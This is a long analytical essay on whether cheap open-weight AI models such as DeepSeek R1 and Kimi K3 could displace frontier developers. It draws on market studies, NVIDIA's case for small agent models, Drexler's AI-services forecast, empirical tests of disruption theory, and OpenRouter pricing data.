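The Nasdaq 100 fell by almost the same amount after R1 and after Kimi K3, but different companies took the largest losses. Taboga thinks investors took R1's cheap training as a sign that developers would need fewer chips. Kimi K3 gave no such sign. It added another competitor at an existing price, and it seemed to hurt other Chinese developers most, such as Zhipu AI, which had made the highest-scoring open-weight model until then. Alibaba also publishes strong open-weight models, but it has large businesses in other fields, and its shares barely moved.

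If investors judged correctly, Kimi K3 was a greater threat to its fellow challengers than to the frontier. That fits Taboga's argument better than the idea that challengers gain together at the incumbents' expense. But the evidence is weak. Both periods fell in earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing semiconductor companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The futures on OpenAI and Anthropic may trade too thinly to be reliable. Taboga chose the dates partly from market commentary, and he warns that other news could have exaggerated or hidden the effect of each release.

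Some of the alarm over R1 also passed quickly. When Obsolete discussed the episode in February 2025, Nvidia's shares were down only 1% for the month. In the week of the crash, SoftBank was reportedly seeking to invest up to $25 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of almost $300 billion, nearly double the previous October's. Obsolete argued that such a valuation made no sense if AI models were about to become a commodity.

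A study of many releases can average out some of the unrelated news. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. The study focuses on US government bond yields, the annual return investors earn by buying the bonds at their current price. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had earlier found that long-term yields fell around the release of mostly closed models.

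Björkegren followed yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Because many of these periods overlap, he estimated the effects of both kinds of release together:

daily change in yield = effect of any open release nearby + effect of any closed release nearby + general trend + unexplained change

Each effect can vary by day within the period, and the total is the sum of the daily effects. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The difference was statistically strong, and no single release accounted for it. The rise around open releases was less certain, and in some of his checks he could not distinguish it from the trend. He found no comparable split when he instead divided the models by quality, by distance from the frontier or, among the open ones,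 by whether they were Chinese.

The result suggests that investors interpret open and closed releases differently, though it is unclear why. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead more firms to borrow and invest in their own AI, or that investors might expect a different rate of economic growth. All of this assumes that developers do not time open and closed releases to different bond market conditions. Björkegren discloses an advisory post at a Microsoft institute.

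His share-price results are more directly relevant to displacement, but they are too imprecise to be conclusive. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Over the whole period, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases. He could not study OpenAI and Anthropic, the two incumbents that depend most on selling models, because their shares were not publicly traded.

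## The case for small specialised models and a future of AI services

R1 and Kimi K3 are large, general models that challenged frontier systems. A separate argument is that much of AI's work will go to models small enough to run on a laptop, each tuned for one job. Some writers go further and expect AI to be many bounded services instead of one general agent. Neither idea depends on DeepSeek or on open weights.

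### Small models inside agents

In June 2025, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA made a detailed case for small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They define a small language model as one that can run on a consumer device fast enough to serve one user's agent, and they count every other language model as large. They set no parameter limit because it would rise as devices improve. Their forecast therefore gets easier to fulfil each year, since a model that needs a server today may run fast enough on a laptop in 2030 to count as small.

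Belcak and colleagues start from how agents use models. A travel company's agent, for example, might call a model once to work out what a customer wants, again to extract the dates from an email, and again to write a request to an airline's booking system. The developer gives the model instructions that limit each call to that one job. Belcak and colleagues conclude that most agents use only a narrow part of a large model's abilities. They argue that small models are capable enough for this work, better suited to it and cheaper.

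On capability, they cite results for seven families of small models, mostly on skills that agents need, such as using tools, writing code and following instructions. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and coding while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2, with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. Small models can also make up for their size by drawing on outside information. DeepMind's RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters and a large text database to consult, performed about as well as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

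Some of these comparisons favour the small models because the large ones, such as GPT-3 from 2020, were already old. They are good evidence that small models match earlier large ones after a delay, a pattern that defenders of cheap open-weight models also rely on. The results are weaker evidence that a small model can match the best large model of its own date across everything an agent does.

The claim that small models are better suited to agents is largely about predictability. Programs that receive requests from a model expect an exact format and may fail if a single field is wrong. A large model has learned many formats and occasionally uses the wrong one. A developer can tune a small model on one format in a few hours of computing, and retune it overnight when the rules change. NVIDIA's *How Small Language Models Are Key to Scalable Agentic AI*, a later post that also promotes the company's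 software, claims that such a model won't produce malformed output because it hasn't learned any other format. This is too strong, since a small model has usually seen other formats in general training before it is tuned. Even a correctly formatted request can contain errors, such as a wrong date.

Belcak and colleagues say that running a 7-billion-parameter model involves 10 to 30 times less delay, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Most of that range follows from size, because the larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters. Compared with R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, the saving in computation is only about fivefold. The later NVIDIA post gives the same range for a comparison with a 405-billion-parameter model, so the figure is best treated as a rough guide.

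### How many calls could move

Belcak and colleagues examined three open-source agents and estimated what share of their calls to large models could go to tuned small ones. They judged this from the kinds of work each agent does and reported no trial replacements. The last column of the table adds a simple calculation, which assumes that every call costs the same and that a small model costs a twentieth as much:

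remaining bill = (1 − share replaced) + share replaced ÷ 20

| Agent | What it does | Calls that could move | Work that still needs a large model | Remaining bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with roles such as architect and engineer | 60% | System design, planning and debugging | 43% |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows that use several online services | 40% | Reasoning over many steps, long conversations | 62% |
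| Cradle | Operates ordinary programs by reading the screen and simulating a user's input | 70% | Changing screens and unfamiliar errors | 34% |

Even if small models were free, MetaGPT's bill would fall by only 60%. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the large model would still handle the harder calls, which are likely to use more tokens. On these estimates, suppliers of large models would keep 30% to 60% of the calls and perhaps a larger share of the revenue.

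This result is more modest than the paper's title suggests, but it fits the paper's recommendation of a mixed system that uses small models by default and large ones sparingly. The later NVIDIA post compares small models to factory workers and large ones to consultants.

### Moving work from a large model to small ones

Belcak and colleagues set out six steps for a developer who wants to make the change:

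1. Log every call the agent makes to a model, except those that handle conversation with the user. The log should include the prompt, the answer and the contents of any request to a tool.
2. Collect between 10,000 and 100,000 examples, which is usually enough to tune a small model, and remove personal, medical or confidential details.
3. Use clustering software, which groups similar items automatically, to find tasks that recur, such as extracting data or summarising one type of document.
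4. Choose one or more small models to try for each task, considering their abilities, test results, licences and memory requirements.
5. Tune each model on the examples for its task. A common method, LoRA, trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The developer can also use distillation.
6. Retrain the small models as new data arrives, along with the router, the component that decides which model receives each request.

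In the travel example, the log might contain 30,000 similar requests to extract dates from emails. The developer would tune a small model on these and use it for all later requests of that kind, while disputes about cancelled flights would still go to the large model.

The procedure needs a large model to do the work first, because its logged answers become the training examples. A frontier developer would therefore earn money from each new task until the customer had collected enough data to move the task to a small model. The small model may learn the large one's mistakes, although Belcak and colleagues suggest keeping only examples from jobs that succeeded overall. Their six steps do not include a trial to check that the small model matches the large one before replacing it, and a cautious company would want to add one.

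### Objections and replies

According to Belcak and colleagues, the most common objection is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. Studies of scaling have found that larger models perform better in general. Some researchers also think large models have a "semantic hub", a shared internal representation that lets them apply what they learn in one language or type of data to another.

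Belcak and colleagues reply that the scaling studies compare models of the same design, but small models can use designs that suit their size. Developers can also tune a small model for the task or give it more time to reason. Belcak and colleagues doubt that the hub matters much in an agent, because agents break complex problems into simple parts.

These replies are only partly convincing. A developer can tune a large model too, and extra reasoning offsets some of the savings. Breaking a problem into simple parts is difficult, and either a programmer or a capable model has to do it correctly before the small models can start.

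Another objection concerns the economics of running many models. A large provider can keep its chips busy by pooling requests from thousands of customers, but a model that only extracts dates may sit idle for most of the day. If the small model costs a twentieth as much per request when fully used but is busy only 5% of the time, it saves nothing over a large model that is always busy. The company running the small model also needs staff to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept that the objection is valid and say the answer depends on the case. They expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help small models.

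They also concede that large models might keep their lead simply because the industry is built around them. By their figures, investment in the cloud infrastructure that hosts these models reached $57 billion in 2024, about ten times the estimated market for API access to them. They give no timetable for the shift to small models.

The group invited criticism and promised to publish it. NVIDIA (2025) has posted one exchange, from July 2025, and mentions a backlog of others. In it, Alexei Novikov pointed out that a growing number of people see large reasoning models as an alternative to agents that follow a planned workflow. He also thought small models would help financial institutions adopt agents, because many cannot send confidential data to an outside provider. "Peter", who signed the reply, said that small models could also reason within specialised tasks, but agreed that some people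 expect reasoning to replace carefully arranged workflows.

Novikov's point may be more serious than the objections in the paper. If one model can plan and complete a whole job by itself, fewer simple calls are left for smaller models. NVIDIA states that the paper's views are the authors' own. The company's commercial interest is mixed in any case, because it sells chips that run models of every size.

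### What Drexler meant by a service

Belcak and colleagues still expect people to use agents, and disagree with common practice mainly about which models those agents should use. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler made a broader forecast about the form advanced AI would take. Many discussions at the time assumed that advanced AI would be a single agent that improved itself and pursued goals in the world. Drexler proposed an alternative called comprehensive AI services.

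Drexler defines a service as a task performed for a client, which can be a person or another program. A self-driving car's planning software, for instance, is the client of a service that recognises objects on the road. Drexler's main example is translation, where the job ends once the translated text is delivered. An excellent translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, so a service can draw on a great deal of knowledge and still have a bounded task. It can also run on a very large model. An agent with a bounded task also counts as a service, and Drexler expected many such agents.

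He explained how services could together cover all tasks by imagining a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of this space, like a tile on a floor, and a broader service is a larger tile. A gap between tiles is a task that no service can yet perform. A request that falls into a gap goes to a service that develops other services, perhaps by tuning a model that does something similar. This developer service covers a wide area but responds slowly the first time, because it has to gather data and train a model. Harder gaps go to broader services that carry out AI research. Together, the services can then learn to do any task, even if no single service can.

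Drexler also suggested a way to match tasks to services, using a method that was already common in machine learning. The system describes each task and each service with a vector, a list of numbers, and compares their directions:

similarity = (task · service) ÷ (length of task × length of service)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If a task has the vector (0.8, 0.6), its similarity to a service at (0.6, 0.8) is 0.96, and to a service at (1, 0) it is 0.80, so the task would go to the first. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers, which the system learns in training. Drexler noted that Alibaba already used a fast search of this kind to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. That is good evidence that the search can work at scale, but it doesn't show whether a system can tell from a task's description which service will do it well.

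### Why Drexler thought general agents unnecessary

Drexler expected specialised parts to do better for the same reason that companies divide work among employees. Organic chemistry and customer relations require largely different knowledge, so people can learn them separately, and there is little to gain from merging the two jobs. He found a similar pattern in a translation model from 2017, in which a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. During training, the networks came to specialise in different aspects of language, although no one had assigned those specialties.

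The translation model is not clear evidence for separate services, however, because its developers trained its networks together as parts of one model. R1 divides work internally in a similar way, and DeepSeek offers it as a single general product.

Drexler then addressed two common reasons for expecting general agents. One was that AI capable of improving itself would almost inevitably become a general agent. He answered that AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing and testing models. Different tools can automate these tasks, so AI can speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself.

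The other reason was that a general agent would be too valuable for developers to resist. Drexler replied that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that services which can create new services could do all of it. He also saw practical advantages in keeping the services separate, because developers can test and reuse them and have competing services check one another's work. A general agent would need the same abilities but hide them inside one system.

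This is a strong argument that services could be sufficient, but Drexler did not compare the costs of the two approaches, and customers might still prefer an agent that saves them from choosing among services. He also expected somebody to build general agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people wanted to, and he thought advanced services would make such agents easier to build.

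### How language models changed the forecast

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his own review of the forecast, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He accepted that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that general agents would be harder to build, and he now thought it likely that developers would build them. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later essay on the forecast, objects that he had neglected foundation models, which developers train broadly and then adapt to many tasks.

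Drexler kept the rest of his position. He observed that developers still adapted general models to particular roles through tuning and instructions, which made them cheaper and more reliable. He also knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable. In June 2025 he wrote in *AI Prospects* that even being a generalist was becoming a specialised role, a view that treats a general model as one component among many.

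In his review, he also predicted that the services that deal directly with people would interpret what a person wants, coordinate other models and gradually come to act like general agents. This makes the forecast harder to test, because someone who asks one assistant for everything might be using a collection of services without knowing it. The popularity of general assistants is therefore compatible with Drexler's account of how developers will build AI, but it is evidence against the different forecast that customers will buy AI as many separate services.

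### The link through modular products

Disruption theory offers one possible explanation of how cheap models could lead to separate services. It depends on the distinction between interdependent and modular products that Christensen and Michael Raynor drew in *The Innovator's Solution*. A product is interdependent when changing one part affects the others unpredictably, so one company has to develop those parts together. In a modular product, clear specifications describe how the parts fit, so different companies can make them.

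In a 2002 paper, Christensen, Matt Verlinden and George Westerman argued that whether integrated or modular products have the advantage depends on how well existing products meet buyers' needs. While products fall short, integrated companies have the advantage because they can adjust all the parts together to maximise performance. Once performance exceeds what buyers need, buyers care more about price, speed and fit with their own requirements. Modular products then overtake integrated ones because their makers can replace one part without redesigning the rest. Integrated companies can regain the advantage if buyers' needs again exceed what existing products offer.

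The Open Group's *Product Architecture*, a guide from a technology standards organisation, applies this idea to the personal computer. Modular PCs defeated non-modular minicomputers by offering sufficient performance at a lower price, although the guide says that other factors, such as the cost of sales, also contributed. It also describes how integration helped the clothing retailer Zara, which linked design closely to customer demand and made small batches near its markets, so it could deliver new designs within weeks. Zara's customers valued speed, and an integrated company could deliver faster. If AI buyers stop paying for extra intelligence and start paying for reliability, the frontier developers might similarly have the advantage.

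None of these authors makes the whole argument from cheap models to AI services. Drexler relies on software engineering and the division of labour, and Belcak and colleagues rely on costs and the design of agents. The later NVIDIA post comes closest to joining the ideas. It compares the move to small models with the replacement of monolithic servers by microservices, which are small programs that each do one job, but it makes no claim about overshoot. The following chain is therefore assembled here from separate sources:

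1. Frontier models already perform better than most buyers need.
2. These buyers therefore choose mainly on price and on how well a product fits their work.
3. Competition of this kind favours modular systems, with parts from different companies.
4. Narrow models are the cheapest adequate parts for most tasks.
5. Customers therefore buy AI mainly as many bounded services and have little use for general agents.

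Modular AI systems will not necessarily use narrow models. The PC was modular, but its processor was general-purpose. An AI product can likewise combine one company's software with another's search system and still send every request to the same general model. Narrow models will replace general ones only if they save more than it costs to build, run and check a large number of them.

The final step is also uncertain, because a product's scope can differ from that of the models it uses. If a frontier developer sold translation, coding and document review as separate products that all ran on its best model, customers would be buying bounded services without any disruption from below.

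## How attacks from below have fared in other industries

People who compare DeepSeek to the steel minimills assume that Nucor's success was typical. R1's low price was a serious warning to OpenAI if most cheap, inferior products eventually displace the market leaders, but a much weaker one if most of them fail.

### The disk-drive evidence

In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) studied disk drives because the industry changed quickly. He recalls a friend's remark that geneticists study fruit flies instead of humans because a fly is born, matures and dies within a day. Disk-drive makers moved through five sizes of disk, from 14 inches across to 2.5, fast enough for him to watch the same contest several times.

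Christensen found that when an innovation let disk drives store more data, which existing customers wanted, incumbents usually led and kept their position. When an innovation made drives smaller, lighter and more rugged, entrants led, and incumbents languished or failed. He put the chance of successful growth at 37% for entrants that took the disruptive route, against 6% for those that took the sustaining one.

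Christensen's comparison is the best evidence for the theory because it includes entrants that failed. Nearly two-thirds of the disruptive entrants in it did not succeed. He measured success by the entrants' own growth, so an entrant could succeed without ruining an incumbent.

The disk-drive record is not an independent test of the theory, since Christensen derived the theory from it. He also wrote that no other industry in history had seen such rapid and pervasive change. Even within the industry, the theory did not always predict correctly. In 1995 Christensen and Joseph Bower suggested that new competitors with 1.8-inch drives would displace companies that stayed with the 2.5-inch size. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry 20 years later, and nobody still made 1.8-inch drives.

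Michael Raynor, Christensen's co-author on *The Innovator's Solution*, tried to test the theory's predictions more directly in experiments he described in *The Innovator's Manifesto* (2011). Business students judged which of Intel's new ventures would survive, without knowing the outcomes. Raynor reported that they predicted more accurately when they used disruption theory. Predicting an unknown outcome is a harder test than explaining a known one, so this counts in the theory's favour. But all the ventures came from one company, which had already chosen them as promising, and a venture can survive without displacing a competitor.

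### Thirty-six technologies in seven markets

In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2011) studied every technology ever sold in seven markets, including lighting, computer printers and painkillers, rather than picking famous cases. They followed these 36 technologies for an average of 50 years. They defined a technology by its scientific principle, so incandescent bulbs, which heat a wire, and LEDs, which use a semiconductor, counted separately.

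They compared each new technology with the best-performing one already on sale, using one measure for each market, such as light per watt for lamps. If the new technology started out worse, they called it a lower attack. They recorded a firm disruption when a company selling the new technology, whether an entrant or an incumbent, gained a larger market share than the biggest company selling the leading old technology.

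Sood and Tellis then estimated the hazard of disruption, which is the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened already. Simplified, their model is:

ln(hazard) = baseline for that year + a × (entrant) + b × (lower attack) + c × (lower price) + other factors

Each term in brackets is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. The other factors are firm size, the order in which technologies entered and how much the new technology had recently improved. In the 2010 working paper, b is −2.60 for firm disruption, so the hazard was about 93% lower when the new technology started below. It was about 95% lower when the technology came from an entrant.

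The underlying counts are more encouraging for DeepSeek's prospects than these estimates, which look very poor. The figures in this table are calculated from the percentages in the working paper.

| Who introduced the technology | Performance at entry | Technologies | Firm disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant | Worse | 8 | 2 |
| Incumbent | Worse | 9 | 3 |
| Entrant | Better | 11 | 1 |
| Incumbent | Better | 8 | 2 |

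Technologies that started out worse led to firm disruption in five of 17 cases, compared with three of 19 for those that started out better. The model gives the opposite result. It also implies that an incumbent with a better technology is more than 250 times as likely to cause firm disruption in a given year as an entrant with a worse one, yet each group caused two of the eight disruptions.

The two sets of numbers can differ because the model, unlike the table, allows for price, timing and the other factors. But the sample contained only eight firm disruptions, far too few to give dependable estimates of six influences and a trend over time. The safest conclusion from the study is that starting below was no great advantage, and that incumbents introduced worse technologies about as often as entrants did.

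The study has another limitation that matters more for AI. Only four of the 36 technologies were cheaper than the dominant one when they entered, and only two of those four started out worse. So 15 of the 17 technologies that started out worse were also more expensive, unlike minimill reinforcing bar or R1. In the study's model, a lower price raised the hazard of firm disruption by about 42%, the only prediction drawn from Christensen that the data supported. In a later summary, Sood and Tellis (2014) add that price mattered less than quality.

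R1 would not count as a new technology under Sood and Tellis's definition, because it works on the same principles as OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they did not test design improvements or new business models, the kinds of innovation people usually credit to DeepSeek.

Two of their other findings apply more easily to AI. Firms were disrupted about ten years after the new technology overtook the old one in performance, so a market leader can look healthy long after a rival has a better product. The pioneer also often failed to benefit. Optel introduced liquid-crystal displays, but Samsung used them to become the market leader. Cheap AI models could likewise displace OpenAI without DeepSeek becoming the market leader.

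### The 77 cases

In a 2015 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh applied their four-element test to 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had presented as disruptions in two books. They consulted about 80 experts on the industries concerned. According to King's later essay *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, 58% of the experts were academics, and most of the others had written histories of the industries, worked in them or analysed them for investors.

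| Element | Cases that had it | Example of a case that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | 53 of 77 | Local butchers before centralised meatpacking |
| The improvements overshot customers' needs | 17 of 77 | Local computer networks, where customers kept finding uses for more speed |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 of 77 | Postal services facing email |
| Incumbents floundered | 48 of 77 | Business lenders, whose existing work credit scoring supported |

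Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four elements. They included Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks. If the elements were unrelated, four or five cases would have had all of them by chance, so the data offer little evidence that the elements tend to occur together.

The most common objection is that King and Baatartogtokh read the theory too strictly. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) calls their view "very literal". But they scored generously, counting an element of the theory as present when experts on the same case disagreed.

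To establish overshoot, the surveyed experts had to say whether products were improving faster than most customers could absorb, according to the questions MIT Sloan Management Review printed with the article. But an attack from below can begin when only the least demanding customers have more than they need, so a case could fail this test and still fit Christensen's account of how an entrant gets its start.

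The true number of cases with overshoot is thus probably higher than 17, but it is unlikely to be close to 77, because some experts doubted that overshoot was possible in their field. For example, a doctor whom King and Baatartogtokh asked about surgery wondered whether overshoot would mean too little risk of death. Even in computing, where they had expected to find overshoot often, the experts thought it was rare.

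The experts also gave other reasons why incumbents lost, for example in steel, the favourite comparison for DeepSeek. While trade laws protected American steelmakers from foreign competition, they agreed to labour contracts with expensive health care and pensions, which they could not afford once the barriers fell. The minimills were therefore competing with companies that were already in trouble. OpenAI has no such pension burden, but its long commitments to pay for data centres could have a similar effect if the price of AI fell sharply.

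In at least 40% of the cases, changing conditions gave large companies a greater advantage, which left room for fewer companies overall. In at least 30%, a new opportunity attracted many entrants. Incumbents pursued it too, but the entrants outnumbered them and so were more likely to include the eventual winner.

### Why incumbents moved late

If incumbents lose partly because they respond late, the reason for the delay matters. Christensen stressed the pull of existing customers and profits on a company's decisions. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator’s Dilemma*, went back to the disk-drive industry to measure how much of the delay came from each of three forces:

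- **Cannibalisation.** An incumbent's new product takes sales from its old one. If the new drive would earn $10 million but cost the company $6 million in lost sales of the old drive, the incumbent gains only $4 million from launching it, while an entrant would gain the full $10 million.
- **Pre-emption.** An incumbent has more to lose from new competitors, so it may launch early to keep them out.
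- **Development costs.** Experience may make the new product cheaper for an incumbent to develop, or bureaucracy may make it more expensive.

Igami's 2013 draft reports that across four changes of disk size, only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the new size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants.

Igami built a model of the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would switch between the two sizes. From this he calculated what each type of company would earn with any number of competitors. He looked for the development costs that best explained when companies had actually entered the market, adopted the new drive or left. Finally, he ran the model again with companies ignoring one force at a time, to see how much of the gap between incumbents and entrants disappeared.

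Cannibalisation explained at least 57% of the gap (51% in the 2013 draft). Incumbents held back even though they could develop the new drives more cheaply than entrants and had strong reasons to pre-empt them. Much of the delay that other researchers had blamed on sluggish organisations may therefore have resulted from a reasonable decision to protect existing profits.

This supports Christensen's view that a capable incumbent can have good reasons to wait, and it quantifies those reasons. The main objection is that Igami's model assumes companies look ahead and choose whatever is most profitable. It doesn't clearly allow for managers who simply misjudged the new drives, so some mistakes may appear in it as calculated decisions. It also covers only one transition in an unusually turbulent industry, and it explains why incumbents were late, not how often they fail.

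### What the odds might be

None of these researchers followed every cheap entrant in a wide range of industries and counted how many displaced the leaders, so their work doesn't provide a good base rate for DeepSeek.

The 77 cases do not show how often cheap entrants win, because Christensen and Raynor had little reason to write about entrants that disappeared. Suppose that 100 cheap products enter various markets and five displace the incumbent. An author writing about disruption will naturally choose examples from the five. Experts might then find that only one of the five, or 20%, fitted the theory in every respect. That would mean the other four succeeded in some other way, and the success rate of cheap products would still be 5%. Likewise, the 9% that King and Baatartogtokh found is the share of cases that fitted the theory, not the chance that a cheap entrant wins. The 62% of cases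 in which incumbents floundered does not measure that chance either. King acknowledges in his essay that the sample was not random and that it favoured the theory.

The table drawn from Sood and Tellis is closer to what is needed because they included the failures. Two of the eight worse technologies that entrants introduced (25%) led to firm disruption. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. Christensen's 37% comes from a larger group of companies but measures an easier kind of success.

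There is also reason to be suspicious of the label "disruptive" itself. *Does Technology Disruption Always Mean Industry Disruption?* (2008) compared media coverage with industry statistics and found several technologies that the press had called disruptive but that never displaced the established companies. The label can also be revised after the event. Christensen predicted in 2007 that the iPhone would not succeed, and King notes on EIX, a website about entrepreneurship, that Christensen later called it disruptive to personal computers instead of to other phones. Such revisions make the theory less useful for prediction than its list of successes suggests.

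On this evidence, any particular cheap entrant will probably fail to displace the leaders, though the chance that at least one of many succeeds is higher. If six challengers each had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 47%. Chinese developers share many of the same methods and the same difficulty in buying advanced chips, so their chances are not independent and the real figure would be lower. But it is still much more likely that some challenger will displace OpenAI than that DeepSeek will.

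### How AI models differ from steel and disk drives

These odds come from industries that made physical products, mostly in the twentieth century. AI differs from those industries in some ways that raise the odds and others that lower them.

AI developers release new models every few months. A two-year delay, as in Igami's data, would span several generations of models, so an AI incumbent that hesitates is likely to fall further behind than a maker of disk drives did. But each new model also gives the incumbent another chance to win customers back, so an entrant's lead is more likely to be brief. Sood and Tellis found four cases in which the lead in performance changed hands more than once, even in markets that moved far more slowly. Because AI generations are so short, the steel industry's timetable is a poor guide to how long these shifts will take.

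A minimill company that wanted to double its output had to build more furnaces, but once DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, other companies can expand the supply at their own expense. Cheap models are therefore more likely to spread quickly and take revenue from incumbents. However, the entrant is less likely to replace those incumbents, because other companies can earn the money from running its model. An open-weight developer may then have to fund its move upmarket from elsewhere, such as a parent company or a government.

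Distillation lets entrants learn directly from the leader's product, which disk-drive makers could not do. This improves their odds of staying close to the frontier much more than their odds of passing it. Entrants that depend on incumbents can still disrupt them. Minimills melt scrap, much of which began as steel from integrated mills, yet they took over a large part of the industry. But while old scrap still makes good steel, a new model trained on an old model's answers will not match today's best.

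Rising training costs help incumbents more. King and Baatartogtokh found many cases where economies of scale left room for only a few companies, and AI may be heading the same way if each new frontier model costs more than the last. A large entrant could survive, but by then it would need a budget like an incumbent's and would have trouble staying cheap.

Finally, an AI developer can sell models at every price. A steelmaker with blast furnaces could not easily produce steel as a minimill did, but a frontier developer can distil its best model into a smaller one and sell both through the same API. The main reason not to do so is that the cheap model may take customers from the best one. Suppose the developer earns $10 a month from a customer who uses its best model and would earn $2 if that customer moved to the cheap one. By offering the cheap model, the developer loses $8 if the customer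 would otherwise have stayed with the best one, but gains $2 if the customer would otherwise have left for DeepSeek. The cheap model is therefore worth offering if more than 80% of the customers who switch to it would otherwise have left.

Before R1, customers who wanted a cheap reasoning model had few options, so an incumbent could protect its profits by waiting to offer one. Each good open-weight model weakens that reason to wait. Incumbents that can sell at every price are therefore less likely to lose their customers, but they still lose the $8 a month they used to earn from each customer who switches to a cheaper model.

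A shortage of chips would have the opposite effect. A developer that cannot serve everyone has to choose between cheap requests and expensive ones, much as department stores had to choose between paint and cosmetics. It would usually earn more from the expensive requests, and it would then make sense to leave the cheap ones to DeepSeek.

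## Whether frontier models exceed what buyers need

Cheaper models can disrupt frontier developers from below only if many of those developers' customers could do without the best model. Department stores could similarly leave paint to discounters because shoppers did not need a department store to buy it. King and Baatartogtokh found that products exceeded customers' needs in only 17 of 77 supposed disruptions, so the claim that frontier models do so needs its own evidence. Buyers' choices and spending are better evidence than benchmark scores, which measure ability whether or not anyone has a use for it.

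### How a satisfied buyer chooses

The management scholar Ron Adner explained overshoot from the buyer's side in a 2002 article, *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* Each buyer has a minimum requirement and won't buy a product that falls short of it at any price. Above that minimum, each improvement adds less value than the last. Price therefore matters more as products improve, and eventually a buyer may prefer the worse product because the money it saves exceeds the value of the better one's extra performance.

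Whether a frontier model exceeds what a buyer needs depends on the difference in price as well as on performance. Suppose a company wants a model to file its customers' emails. A model that files 80% correctly is useless to it, because staff would have to check everything. Filing 90% correctly is worth $100 a month to the company, and filing 98% correctly is worth $140. A frontier model that achieves 98% and costs $60 a month leaves the company $80 better off. Once a $10 model reaches 90%, the company switches, because the cheaper model leaves it $90 better off. The frontier model's extra accuracy is still worth $40 to the company, but it costs another $50. If the frontier model had cost $45, the company would have kept it.

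Adner also examined what he called preference overlap, the extent to which different groups of buyers value the same improvements. An entrant that improves its product for its first customers threatens the mainstream only if mainstream buyers want those improvements too. AI shows some sign of overlap. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others, so a cheap model that gets better at mathematics has probably become more useful to programmers as well.

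Adner and Zemsky's later formal model, in *Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition* (2005), showed that the threat of disruption also depends on how fast technology improves, how many firms use each technology, the relative size of the groups of buyers, and whether firms can charge different buyers different prices. AI developers can charge different prices by selling several models.

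### A small window on the market

Much of the public evidence about which models businesses choose comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one API. The developer picks a model, and OpenRouter sends each request to a company that runs it. If several companies run the model, OpenRouter can choose among them by price or speed. It makes most of its money from a fee of about 5% on customer spending.

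OpenRouter is a very small part of the market. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that their OpenRouter data covers just under 1% of all inference (running trained models to answer requests). According to Demirer and colleagues, OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Microsoft's Azure cloud service reported for a single quarter.

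OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that most are young companies and people building apps. Programming accounts for nearly half of recent tokens, while technology questions and role-play, in which the model plays a character, account for roughly 15% each. The figures leave out ChatGPT subscriptions and requests that companies send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. People who choose a marketplace designed for comparing and switching models probably care more about price than most buyers do, so OpenRouter's figures are more likely to overstate demand for cheap models than to understate it.

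Demirer and colleagues checked many of their results against the records of business customers on Azure. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and a third also works at Amazon, and both companies sell access to open and closed models. Three of the four published a later version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In its abstract, reproduced in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (Taylor, 2026), they repeat the findings that open models are about 90% cheaper than comparable closed ones and that demand for intelligence varies widely by use.

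### Equal scores at unequal prices

To measure a model's intelligence, Demirer and colleagues use an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines eight benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and coding. GPT-4, the best model for about a year from 2023, scores 0.24, and the best model of December 2025 scores just over 0.7. They then estimated how price varies with this score and with other features across 152 models:

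ln(price) = constant + a × (index score) + b × (open weights) + other features

The term for open weights is 1 for an open model and 0 for a closed one. In one of the fuller versions of the calculation, its coefficient b is −2.00, so an open model's price is e⁻², or about 13.5%, of the price of a closed model with the same score. That is a saving of roughly 87%, and the other versions give 85% to 91%.

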